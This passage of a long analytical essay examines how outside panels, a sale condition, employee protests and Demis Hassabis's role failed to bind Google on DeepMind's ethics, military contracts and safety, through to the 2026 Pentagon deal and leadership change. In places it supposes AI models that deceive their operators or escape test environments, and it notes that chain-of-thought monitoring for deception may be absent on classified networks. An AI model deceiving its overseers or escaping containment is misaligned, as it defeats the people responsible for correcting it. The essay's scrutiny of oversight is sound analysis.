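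Five months later, on 13 November, DeepMind announced that Google would take over the health unit, and the panel would close. DeepMind said the panel focused too much on Britain to suit an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. The reviewers had indeed spent most of their time on British hospitals, but DeepMind could have added reviewers from other countries. Huppert says neither Google Health nor the part of DeepMind that kept the medical research has used an equivalent panel since.

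No one has shown that Google closed the panel to punish it for a particular finding. Google had business reasons to combine its health projects, and the panel ended along with the unit it was attached to. That is hardly reassuring, because it means Google could remove the outside check without having to reject its advice.

### How much the panel changed

Huppert thinks the panel caused several improvements, and the reports support this. In 2017 the reviewers criticised DeepMind for doing too little to involve patients. A year later they called this the area that had changed most, with a new patient group, public events and a full day of discussion about the values DeepMind should adopt. DeepMind also dealt with the security weaknesses, and it published new hospital contracts, as the panel had recommended.

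All of this was in DeepMind's interest, since it needed hospitals and patients to trust it. The panel is not known to have made DeepMind give up anything important it wanted to do.

Jake Metcalf, a technology ethics researcher, described a similar pattern in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, MIT Technology Review's collection of expert views on ATEAC. He argued that "ethics" covers both the routine work of reducing harm and the judgement that a product should not exist. A halt order falls into the second category. Metcalf thought companies are happy to have help with the routine work but are terrified of the judgement.

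The panel also knew little about what Alphabet was planning. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that members had questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations. This seems to contradict Huppert, who says they could see anything they wanted. But he also explains that because the reviewers had not promised confidentiality, nobody could tell them about matters at Alphabet that required it. They could therefore examine the subsidiary closely, but they would probably not have heard about any discussion of moving the health unit to Google.

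The same difficulty would be worse for a panel that reviewed frontier AI. Details of a test for biological weapons risk might help somebody build a weapon, and details of a new model might help a competitor. A company could reasonably refuse to show these to people who were free to publish them. As a compromise, the reviewers could keep the technical details secret but remain free to announce their verdict, including that a system was too dangerous to run.

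The panel's mild record is weak evidence of whether it could restrain DeepMind, because it mostly reviewed an app that did not yet use AI, along with a few medical research projects, and found nothing that called for an emergency halt. Nobody knows what DeepMind would have done if the reviewers had announced that Streams was killing patients, but it would very likely have withdrawn the app, because the hospitals would have stopped using it anyway.

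### Whether the reviewers had reason to be harsh

Mallaby takes a less generous view of the panel and suggests that its members had distorted incentives. This is plausible, because a reviewer gets attention for finding a scandal at a Google company but looks like a dupe for finding everything in order. Harsh reviewers also face no consequences if a useful product reaches hospitals late.

Criticism was the panel's job. Suleyman had asked for people who would be angry with DeepMind, and a panel that only offered praise would have given patients no reason to trust it. The reviewers do not seem to have been hunting for scandal. Their reports contain a good deal of praise, they published legal advice that cleared DeepMind, and in 2018 they wrote that they did not believe DeepMind had a hidden agenda. Their most serious worry was that Alphabet could end the arrangements they had been asked to watch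 over, which it did within five months.

Huppert concedes that the reviewers' criticism had unintended effects. Journalists were used to company reports being softened before release, so they assumed that any fault the panel mentioned hinted at something worse. Openness may have hurt DeepMind more than secrecy would have, which could discourage other companies from being as open.

The reviewers also had some reason to be lenient. Suleyman had appointed them, at first for a year. They were initially unpaid, but DeepMind later agreed to pay each £6,157 a year, the same as a non-executive director of an NHS body receives, according to Quartz. Under the rules described in the 2018 report, the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, and DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. A reviewer who wanted another term therefore had a motive to avoid antagonizing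 DeepMind. The pay was small, though, and most of the reviewers were prominent people with other work.

Mallaby's objection would matter more for a panel with a veto, because exaggerating a risk could then keep a good medicine or a safe model from the public. An advisory panel that exaggerates a risk embarrasses the company, but the company can explain itself and carry on. Anyone who wants outsiders to be able to halt a system therefore has to take more care over their incentives than DeepMind needed to in 2016. The outsiders might, for example, have to publish their reasons and review the decision after a fixed time.

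### Which faults better design could cure

The two panels had three weaknesses between them: people disputed who belonged on ATEAC, neither panel could bind the company, and the owner was free to close both. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is useful for considering remedies because it divides a board's design into five questions, about its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making (including whether decisions are binding), and resources.

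Disputes over membership are the easiest to reduce. Several experts in MIT Technology Review's collection suggested steps that would have taken Google little effort, such as publishing its selection criteria and telling each candidate who the others were. Google could also have asked its own staff about the list in private. Such disputes are avoidable, since the health panel's membership drew little public complaint apart from a suggestion that it needed a data protection specialist.

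The health panel had the advantage of a narrow task. People disagreed about ATEAC's members partly because they disagreed about its purpose. The philosopher Patrick Lin wanted more trained ethicists, the employees wanted people from vulnerable groups, and Google wanted outspoken people who would disagree with each other. Bryson insisted that it was not an ethics board. No eight people could have satisfied everyone, so Google needed to settle the council's responsibilities before it chose the members. Choosing members might be less contentious for a panel that decides whether a model is too dangerous to run, because technical knowledge and financial independence would matter more than political balance.

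A panel can also be given binding power if the owner agrees. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness argued that Google's next panel should have the authority to refuse projects. Vox's coverage of ATEAC, quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), described a more modest remedy in which the panel would publish specific recommendations and Google would have to say whether it had followed them and why. This would not stop a determined company, but DeepMind, which passed over the 2018 recommendation about Alphabet in silence, would have had to act on it or openly refuse. Hospitals could then have taken a refusal into account before signing their contracts.

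Facebook has gone further with its Oversight Board, an outside body that began taking cases in 2020. Facebook agreed to follow the board's rulings on whether particular posts should stay up, but kept the right to reject its advice on general policy. The board shows that a company will sometimes accept binding outside decisions. But halting a flagship model would be far more expensive than losing a ruling on one post, so a company might not accept a binding decision to do that.

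A panel with the power to halt a model would also need to be quick and well funded. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of a product. That schedule would certainly be too slow if a model started to behave dangerously. The health panel's £50,000 paid for a sound audit of one hospital app, but testing a frontier model takes specialist staff, a lot of computing power and access to the model itself, most of which the company would have to supply.

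The owner's freedom to close an ethics panel is the problem that good design does least to solve. A company can promise the panel a fixed term or fund it in advance, as Facebook did when it put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board. This would keep the members in their posts and free to speak, but a company that had lost patience with them could still stop showing them new systems. To prevent that, the members would need a right of access that they could enforce in court.

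The right would also have to remain in force when the technology moves to another company. DeepMind made its promises to the health panel on behalf of DeepMind Health, and they did not carry over when Google took over the work. For a Gemini panel, Alphabet itself would need to sign the agreement, along with any subsidiary that might later receive the model. Changing the panel's members or meeting schedule would not solve this problem, which a special share in DeepMind Technologies would also face.

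The hospitals and the regulator, which Google could not dissolve, were in a stronger position than the reviewers when Google took over. DeepMind had said it would not transfer a hospital's contract without the hospital's consent, and the Information Commissioner's Office said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place.

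## Whether a safety promise survives: weapons and surveillance, 2014 to 2026

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it also agreed to keep the laboratory's technology out of military use. This condition applied immediately, while the ethics board's powers depended on the arrival of AGI. The condition is therefore the clearest test of whether a laboratory can hold its owner to a promise. In April 2026, Google agreed to supply Gemini to the American military for classified work.

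### The condition of sale

Neither company has published the clause, and descriptions of it differ slightly. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026), Hassabis has said that it kept DeepMind's technology from "military or intelligence purposes". TIME describes a promise about military and surveillance purposes. The difference could matter, because a ban on intelligence work might not cover a police force that tracks faces in a crowd, and a ban on surveillance might not cover a spy agency that summarises foreign newspapers.

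The promise would have been hard to enforce even with better wording. Normally, only the buyer and the sellers can enforce a term in a sale contract. The sellers were DeepMind's old shareholders, and the founders among them now worked for Google and were waiting for the rest of their money. The sellers would also have struggled to show that a military contract had caused them any loss. DeepMind could hardly have sued, since Google had chosen its directors.

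At first Google gave up very little by keeping the promise, because DeepMind had almost nothing that a military could buy. That changed as Google began to build DeepMind's research into its cloud services.

### Maven and the AI Principles

The first big fight over military work at Google began in its cloud division, not at DeepMind. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google let the contract, worth a few million dollars, expire in March 2019.

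The protest changed what Google did but did not stop the Pentagon, because the data analysis company Palantir took over the work. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that Maven has since helped select targets in the Iran conflict, with support from Anthropic's Claude.

Google responded to the protest by publishing its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to build weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated "internationally accepted norms". That year it also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

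The principles were broader than the 2014 promise because they covered all of Google, not just DeepMind, but they were also weaker. As TIME points out, they did not rule out military customers, and they let Google build technology that might cause harm if it thought the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Letting an army use Google's AI to plan its supply routes would have broken the 2014 condition, as Hassabis describes it, but not the principles. Google could also change the principles at any time.

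In 2018, DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge not to help anyone build, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed it too. The pledge bound its signatories, at least morally, but not Google.

### How Google dropped the pledge

Google returned to military work gradually. By November 2021 it was seeking a part in the successor to the cloud contract it had given up (Carpenter, 2021, *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again*). In December 2022 it won a share of that $9 billion programme alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It also sold cloud and AI services to the Israeli defence ministry, among others, under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel.

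In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to investigate military use of its technology, cut off military users and set up a body to prevent such use. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told a staff meeting in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. TIME reported that, three months after the letter, the company had met none of the signatories' requests. One employee told the magazine that military contracts were no longer "really our decision".

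The policy behind Ibrahim's assurance lasted about eight more months. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. The post cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. He told Axios that "our values and our intent" were the same as before, and that the benefits of any project would still have to substantially outweigh the risks (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025).

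There is a reasonable case for the change. People in democracies may suffer if authoritarian governments give their armies advanced AI and democracies do not. The old wording also fitted Gemini badly. Injuring people is not the "principal purpose" of a general-purpose model, so Google could perhaps have sold Gemini to the Pentagon and argued that it had kept to the 2018 rules.

But weighing benefits against risks cannot replace a prohibition, because Google does the weighing. Turner (2026) argues in a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that nobody can talk themselves out of it later. He also argues that Google could have helped democracies while restricting how they used its AI, for example by supplying it for missile defence but refusing to let it select human targets.

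### The contract of April 2026

Turner writes that in January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, though OpenAI said it had kept similar restrictions.

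Google was still negotiating in April. According to the organisers of a staff letter, it had proposed language to prevent Gemini being used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed the letter, which reached Pichai on 27 April (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They wanted him to refuse all classified work. They argued mainly that the Pentagon's classified networks have no outside connection, so Google could not see how anyone used its models there.

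Google signed the contract that day. It has not published the text, but The Information obtained the main terms, and other outlets asked lawyers about them:

- **Purpose.** The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement amends an existing contract worth $200 million, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.
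- **Limits.** Under the contract, the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that humans do not properly oversee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wrote in a post quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that "should not", unlike "shall not", creates no enforceable obligation.
- **Veto.** Google gains no right "to control or veto" the government's operational decisions, as long as they are lawful.
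- **Safeguards.** Google must help to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI has said that it kept full control of its own safeguards.

Bullock thought these terms were more permissive than OpenAI's, but he had seen less of OpenAI's contract. Comparing them with Google's own reported proposal is more informative, because Google seems to have asked for a restriction but accepted a statement of preference.

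Kent Walker defended military work in a memo to staff on 28 April, without confirming that the contract existed. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" for years and that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (Miller (2026), in *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, and *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026)). The argument for engagement is good when the company can influence what happens, but it is hard to see how Google could, since it had accepted that it had no veto and would probably not be able to see what the military was doing.

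Google still turns down some military projects. Around the same time, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026). Its reviewers could evaluate that project because they knew what the product was for. Under a contract for any lawful purpose, Google approves the customer once and may never learn about individual uses.

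### Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to prevent the deal. His account is one-sided, and he is angry with several of the people in it, but it is unusually detailed about what a determined insider can try.

Turner did not think Google would care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned. He focused instead on Dean, who helped lead the Gemini project and whom Google could not easily replace. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to act. In March, Dean and other researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, Pentagon officials were already reluctant to depend on Google because it had abandoned Maven, and the brief added to their doubts.

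Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body that would have advised Pichai and the chief scientist on sensitive contracts. Two of its seven seats would have gone to Google's cloud division. Its powers would have been modest. It could not have vetoed a deal, only delayed it by up to ten days. Google would have had to tell its AI staff once a year about any advice it overruled, and to give notice and disclose unresolved findings before dissolving the body.

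On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who liked the idea but expected an answer to take months. The senior staff never answered. Managers had meanwhile assured him that Google would not accept the Pentagon's terms, but he learned from a group chat shortly before midnight that Google had accepted them.

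Turner left on 9 June. He knew of only one other person who had resigned over the contract by then, René Mayrhofer, a security director for Android. Mayrhofer titled his farewell note "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass" (*A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026)).

Turner concludes that Hassabis's place among Google's decision-makers achieved nothing, because the contract contains no binding concession to the staff who objected. This is a fair description of the result but weaker evidence of what happened in private. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, as Turner admits, or may not have opposed the contract at all. Turner similarly infers from the terms that Dean never threatened to resign. Dean left in August, which Turner welcomed as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but Axios reported that Dean told The New York Times he wanted more freedom to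 pursue scientific discoveries.

### The union

Some of Turner's colleagues in London tried to organise instead. In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind voted on whether to seek formal recognition, and 98 per cent were in favour. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) makes clear that only the union's members took part, though some headlines made it sound like a vote of the whole staff. The CWU and another union, Unite, asked to represent about 1,000 people.

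The workers wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore the weapons pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. The founders had wanted a similar ethics body in 2014, but the employees lacked the leverage that the founders had from selling the company.

Google declined to recognise the unions in May but agreed to talks through a public mediation service (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a recognition ballot. A CWU official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith throughout (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek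 UK Union Ballot* (2026)).

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December the organisers were preparing for a ballot of about 1,200 London staff. If they win, Google will have to negotiate with the unions, but perhaps not about the issues that led people to join. Google DeepMind argues that the negotiations would cover only matters such as holiday pay and hours, and the law probably would not force it to bargain over whom it sells to. The right to refuse particular work is a more promising demand, because it concerns employees' own duties. It would also be a safer reason for a strike, since British law protects strikes over working conditions but not purely political ones.

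The campaign has already had one useful effect. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had signed the April letter and supported the union, resigned and published her employment terms, which forbade staff to disparage DeepMind for life. Steinhorn reports that the company is now considering amending them. The clause could have discouraged a safety researcher from warning the public about a dangerous model after leaving. British law protects some whistleblowers regardless of their contracts, but few people would want to risk a court case to establish whether they qualified.

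### Why the staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' influence had never been very direct and had always worked by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that Google gave them up. If so, employees seem to have lost in 2026 both because their protest hurt Google less than in 2018 and because giving in would have hurt it more.

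The 2026 protest was smaller than the one over Maven. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and roughly one in twenty signed the Maven petition. It had about 190,000 at the start of 2026, and that year's letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, or roughly one for every two hundred employees.

One explanation is that employees were more afraid of losing their jobs. Google had dismissed at least 28 people, and by some counts about 50, after protests against Project Nimbus in 2024. Former and current employees said that layoffs had weakened their position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists people once used to organise (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). A third of the April letter's signatories were anonymous.

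Fear cannot be the whole explanation, though. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Google's employees will still sign petitions in large numbers, at least when their own jobs are at stake. DeepMind's leading researchers, who mattered most, also had much better job prospects than other employees. DeepMind had not laid anyone off in years, and rival laboratories were hiring these researchers. Few of them used that advantage to oppose the contract.

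Timing probably mattered as well. In 2018 the staff had months to organise against a contract they knew about, and Google could give in by not renewing it. In 2026 the letter arrived on the day Google signed the agreement, and some employees had not heard of the negotiations. Google would now have to break the agreement to satisfy the staff.

A change in the law explains very little. No statute required Google to sell Gemini to the Pentagon. British law moved slightly in the employees' favour by giving unions a right of access to workplaces, and in November Google agreed to admit recruiters from another union, Prospect (Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Google's own rules did change, and after February 2025 staff could no longer say that a weapons contract would break them. But the Maven protesters had no such rule to cite either, because Google wrote it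 only after they had won.

Money and competition are more convincing explanations. Maven was worth a few million dollars, while the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare. OpenAI and xAI had already signed, so a refusal would have given them a customer that Google wanted. But Google gave up a chance at $10 billion in 2018, when Palantir was just as ready to replace it. The market had grown since then, and Google had also become more willing to do military work.

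In 2018 Google could leave Maven without being punished by the government. By April 2026 it had watched the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Google had more to lose than Anthropic, because it had a large cloud business and was in several antitrust disputes with the same government. The threat of similar punishment probably best explains why Google accepted the Pentagon's terms that spring. Maven may have added to the pressure, because Google had to convince officials who remembered it that the company would not back out again.

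But the threat came too late to explain the whole change. Google had been rebuilding its military business since at least 2021, and it removed the weapons pledge eleven months before the Pentagon's January memo. Google also had a choice. Anthropic refused, challenged the designation in court and still went public in November. Turner notes that a judge called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Google could have survived a refusal too, but its leaders no longer thought refusing was worth the trouble.

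### From a weapons pledge to a halt

Google's response to this dispute does not show that it would treat a dangerous model the same way. The staff objected to what the Pentagon might do with a working model, and nobody claimed that Gemini was malfunctioning. Thoughtful people disagree about such uses for moral and political reasons that no test can settle. But if tests showed that a model deceived its operators or could escape its test environment, Google's executives could examine the evidence. They would also have selfish reasons to take it seriously, since the model would be running on their own machines.

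The government's role also limits the comparison. The government pushed Google to go ahead in this case, but in another it might demand that a company stop, as it did when it froze Anthropic's strongest models in June.

The case is also hard to use as a test because Google did not clearly overrule its laboratory. Hassabis helped announce the end of the weapons pledge and later defended the decision. He may have changed his mind or accepted a policy he could not prevent. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* suggests that Google's control of computing power gives it more leverage over him than he might like to admit. Either way, the 2014 promise lost its most important defender, and nobody outside the company had the right to take his place. A safety veto that only the head of the laboratory could use would have the same weakness, because it would give no protection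 if the head came to agree with the owner, even if everyone else who had relied on it still thought the system was dangerous.

The classified network is the part of the case that bears most directly on a halt. Turner points out that Google DeepMind's safety plans rely partly on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of deception. On a network that Google cannot see, somebody in the military would have to do this monitoring, and he doubts that trained people will be there by default. Google told Reuters that it was providing access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model, including on Google's own infrastructure (Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026)). Turner guesses that, for classified work, the model runs on servers inside the government's secure system.

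If he is right, Google DeepMind could find a serious fault in a model and be able to stop every copy except the one advising the military. The reported terms bar Google from vetoing lawful operational decisions, but they do not settle whether it may withdraw a faulty model. A right to withdraw one would have been a narrower request than a ban on autonomous weapons, and perhaps easier for the Pentagon to accept, because the military would not want to use a model that deceives its own officers.

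## Whether influence inside the company lasts under competition

Hassabis came to think that taking part in Google's decisions would do more for safety than a board with a veto. This was easier to believe while Google led the field and had time to wait. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google has mostly been trying to catch up or stay ahead. If taking part in decisions can keep AI safe under competition, the record since then should contain some evidence of it.

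### A bigger job for Hassabis

Hassabis's authority grew at first. When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, Pichai put him in charge of both. Hassabis worried about AGI, but Google was now asking him to build it faster. Pichai's stated reason for the merger was that a single team with Google's computers would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (quoted in Alba and Love, 2023).

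The new job also gave Hassabis no oversight of how AI products reached the public, according to The Information. This became embarrassing in February 2024, when Gemini's image generator drew German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian people. Google had attached an older image model to the chatbot to get the feature out sooner. In early March, The Information reported, Hassabis told his staff that they built the technology but others at Google released it to users. That October Pichai moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind, which put Hassabis in charge of the chatbot as well as the model.

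After a public failure, Google gave more control to the executive best known for taking AGI's dangers seriously. This is probably the best evidence for influence from inside the company, but Google's motive was at least partly commercial. The Information described the transfer as correcting a mistake that had made it harder for Google to compete with OpenAI.

Google's response to the failure is also mildly encouraging. It switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about three weeks after launching it. Hassabis said publicly that the feature would return within a couple of weeks, but Google took six months to restore it. Google can therefore leave part of its main AI product switched off for half a year despite competition. However, it did this after worldwide ridicule, and the feature was a small part of what Gemini offered.

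### Whether safety concerns have delayed a model

Before ChatGPT was released, Google's ethics reviewers sometimes won arguments. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud division had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to. Google had also blocked new features for reading people's emotions.

Safety concerns are not known to have delayed any leading Gemini model since ChatGPT's release. The nearest example is Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for hard reasoning problems, which Google released in August 2025. Tests suggested that it was approaching the point at which it might help somebody make biological or chemical weapons. Google added safeguards, but there is no sign that this delayed the release. Google (2026) also describes expert reviews before AI launches, and a gradual expansion into new languages and regions to allow time for safety work.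 These practices probably prevent a good deal of ordinary harm, but the description is too general to show whether a reviewer has ever overruled a product team that wanted to go ahead.

The lack of a known case is fairly weak evidence. Companies rarely announce that they nearly released something dangerous, and an insider who gets a problem fixed early may leave no public trace. But Google would have good reason to tell legislators about a model it had held back for safety. Journalists also learned a lot about why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late in 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers blamed the model's weakness at coding. If safety staff had caused one of the three missed deadlines, somebody would probably have mentioned it.

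In one documented case, however, an internal objection did not stop a launch. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that Google's reviewers had judged Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini, not ready for release because it could cause harm. The first person to overrule them was the head of their team, Responsible Innovation, whose job was to represent them. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Bard does not seem to have done serious damage, so the leaders' judgement may have been reasonable.

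Google's Responsible Innovation team was the company's main internal ethics watchdog and checked projects against its AI Principles. In January 2024, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that the team had lost its leader and that Google was restructuring it. Pichai had just put responsible AI at the top of the company's priorities for the year. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

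### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Hassabis had controlled both the model and the app for about five months when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It was Google's strongest model at the time, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google did not publish a model card, the document describing a model's abilities and safety test results.

Google had promised to be more open than this. In 2023 it agreed with the White House to publish safety evaluations for significant new models, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 it signed further commitments on transparency. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available.

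Google published a six-page card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, called the documentation meagre and saw it as part of a race to the bottom. Google published a fuller version on 28 April, nearly five weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

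Nobody has shown that Google released the model before its safety staff had finished testing it, but the delay in publishing still mattered. Google later disclosed that the model's hacking ability had crossed an early-warning threshold, though not the level that Google considers dangerous. Outside researchers would have wanted to know this while millions of people were starting to use the model. Calling the model "experimental" was also a convenient way to get the benefits of a release before meeting the obligations that came with it.

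Google did better in November 2025, when it published a safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in the same month it released the model. Public criticism may have helped. If so, the episode is better evidence that outside pressure works than that influence inside the company does, because Hassabis already had the authority to insist on a model card in March.

### Pressure to move faster

Sergey Brin has pushed hardest for speed. He returned to work on Gemini after ChatGPT appeared, and in February 2025 he wrote a memo recommending at least five days a week in the office and calling 60 hours the "sweet spot" of productivity, according to Fortune (2026). He also complained in the memo that Google kept building "nanny products" with too many filters. He may have been right about some of the filters, since a chatbot that refuses harmless questions annoys people without making anyone safer. But staff who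 work on safeguards would have noticed that one of the company's two controlling shareholders thought its products had too many filters.

In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, Brin told hundreds of employees that Google DeepMind had to move faster. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, adds that he used his implicit power as a founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help. This is one of the areas where many safety researchers most want caution. Brin held no executive post, but his votes and his seat on Alphabet's board made his influence much harder to remove than Hassabis's.

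Pressure also came from staff. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because of the feeling that Google had to catch up. A tired engineer is more likely to miss a worrying result, and may be less willing to report one if it means another month of work.

Gemini 3.5 Pro shows that Google will delay a flagship model even under this much pressure. Google announced it in May 2026 for release the following month and had not released it by early August. But a model that codes badly loses customers, so the product team also wants to fix it. If a model coded very well but occasionally deceived its operators, safety staff could not count on the product team's support.

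### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Pichai announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind. Hassabis became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions.

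Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive. Kavukcuoglu runs it as a senior vice president. Pichai had given him that rank in June 2025, along with the role of Google's chief AI architect, to bring "faster iteration" on products (Reuters (2025)). For the next fourteen months he reported to Hassabis as the laboratory's chief technology officer and directly to Pichai as chief architect, so Pichai could direct him without going through Hassabis well before Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis.

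Jeff Dean's departure, announced the same day, removed another senior figure who might have objected to a dangerous project. Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's development with Dean, left with him. Google said their departures were unrelated to Hassabis's move, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*.

Power was also moving to California. Kavukcuoglu had moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, as had Sebastian Borgeaud, who led important work on coding. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) gives a practical reason for the shift, which is that researchers had worked on two continents since the merger, complicating decisions and frustrating people on both. Google denied that power was shifting. It told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the laboratory's leadership would stay in London, and that the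 laboratory would keep its research autonomy.

The day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu tried to reassure the staff, most of whom had learned of the change when it became public. They said daily work would stay the same, but several non-technical teams would move from the laboratory into Google's corporate structure. Cai describes the reorganisation as a further loss of the autonomy that Google had been reducing since 2014.

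### Did Hassabis jump?

On the more favorable reading, Hassabis chose to step aside. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out. He found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and cared more about curing diseases and preventing AI from causing a catastrophe. Pichai's memo supports this reading. He wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis put "his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI" (ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*).

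The other reading is that Google wanted somebody more commercial. Cai reports that Hassabis had worked against some projects that might have brought in revenue, and that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing and a reputation for being more attuned to business. An engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. In OODA Loop's summary, *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*, a dozen people who knew the company, including current staff, thought the overhaul consolidated power in California as Google tried to commercialise Gemini.

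Both could easily be true. Someone who has lost interest in running a product business is easy to replace, and both sides may be relieved. The reporter Hayden Field, discussing the change on The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, thought it was probably mutual.

The voluntary version is, if anything, worse for Hassabis's argument. If Google had forced him out, defenders of inside influence could say that he had used it and been removed for it. But if he drifted away because he preferred science, the safeguard ended without any dispute, because it depended on one person's interest in the job. Two of Cai's sources said that he began handing Gemini to his deputies shortly after the project started in 2023. If they are right, he had a place in the company's leadership for years but was not closely managing the system most likely to become dangerous.

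Hassabis may still do more for safety as Alphabet's chief scientist than he could while worrying about product launches. According to 9to5Google, he will work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on the standards body he proposed, which suggests that he has some influence on public policy. But such a body would not help him much if he wanted to stop a training run next week, because he would have to persuade Kavukcuoglu or Pichai.

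Since the change, Google has released Gemini 4 and is again among the leaders. This may ease some of the panic, but it will also make the new arrangement look like a success, so Google's executives will have little reason to restore the laboratory's independence.

### Moving the responsibility unit

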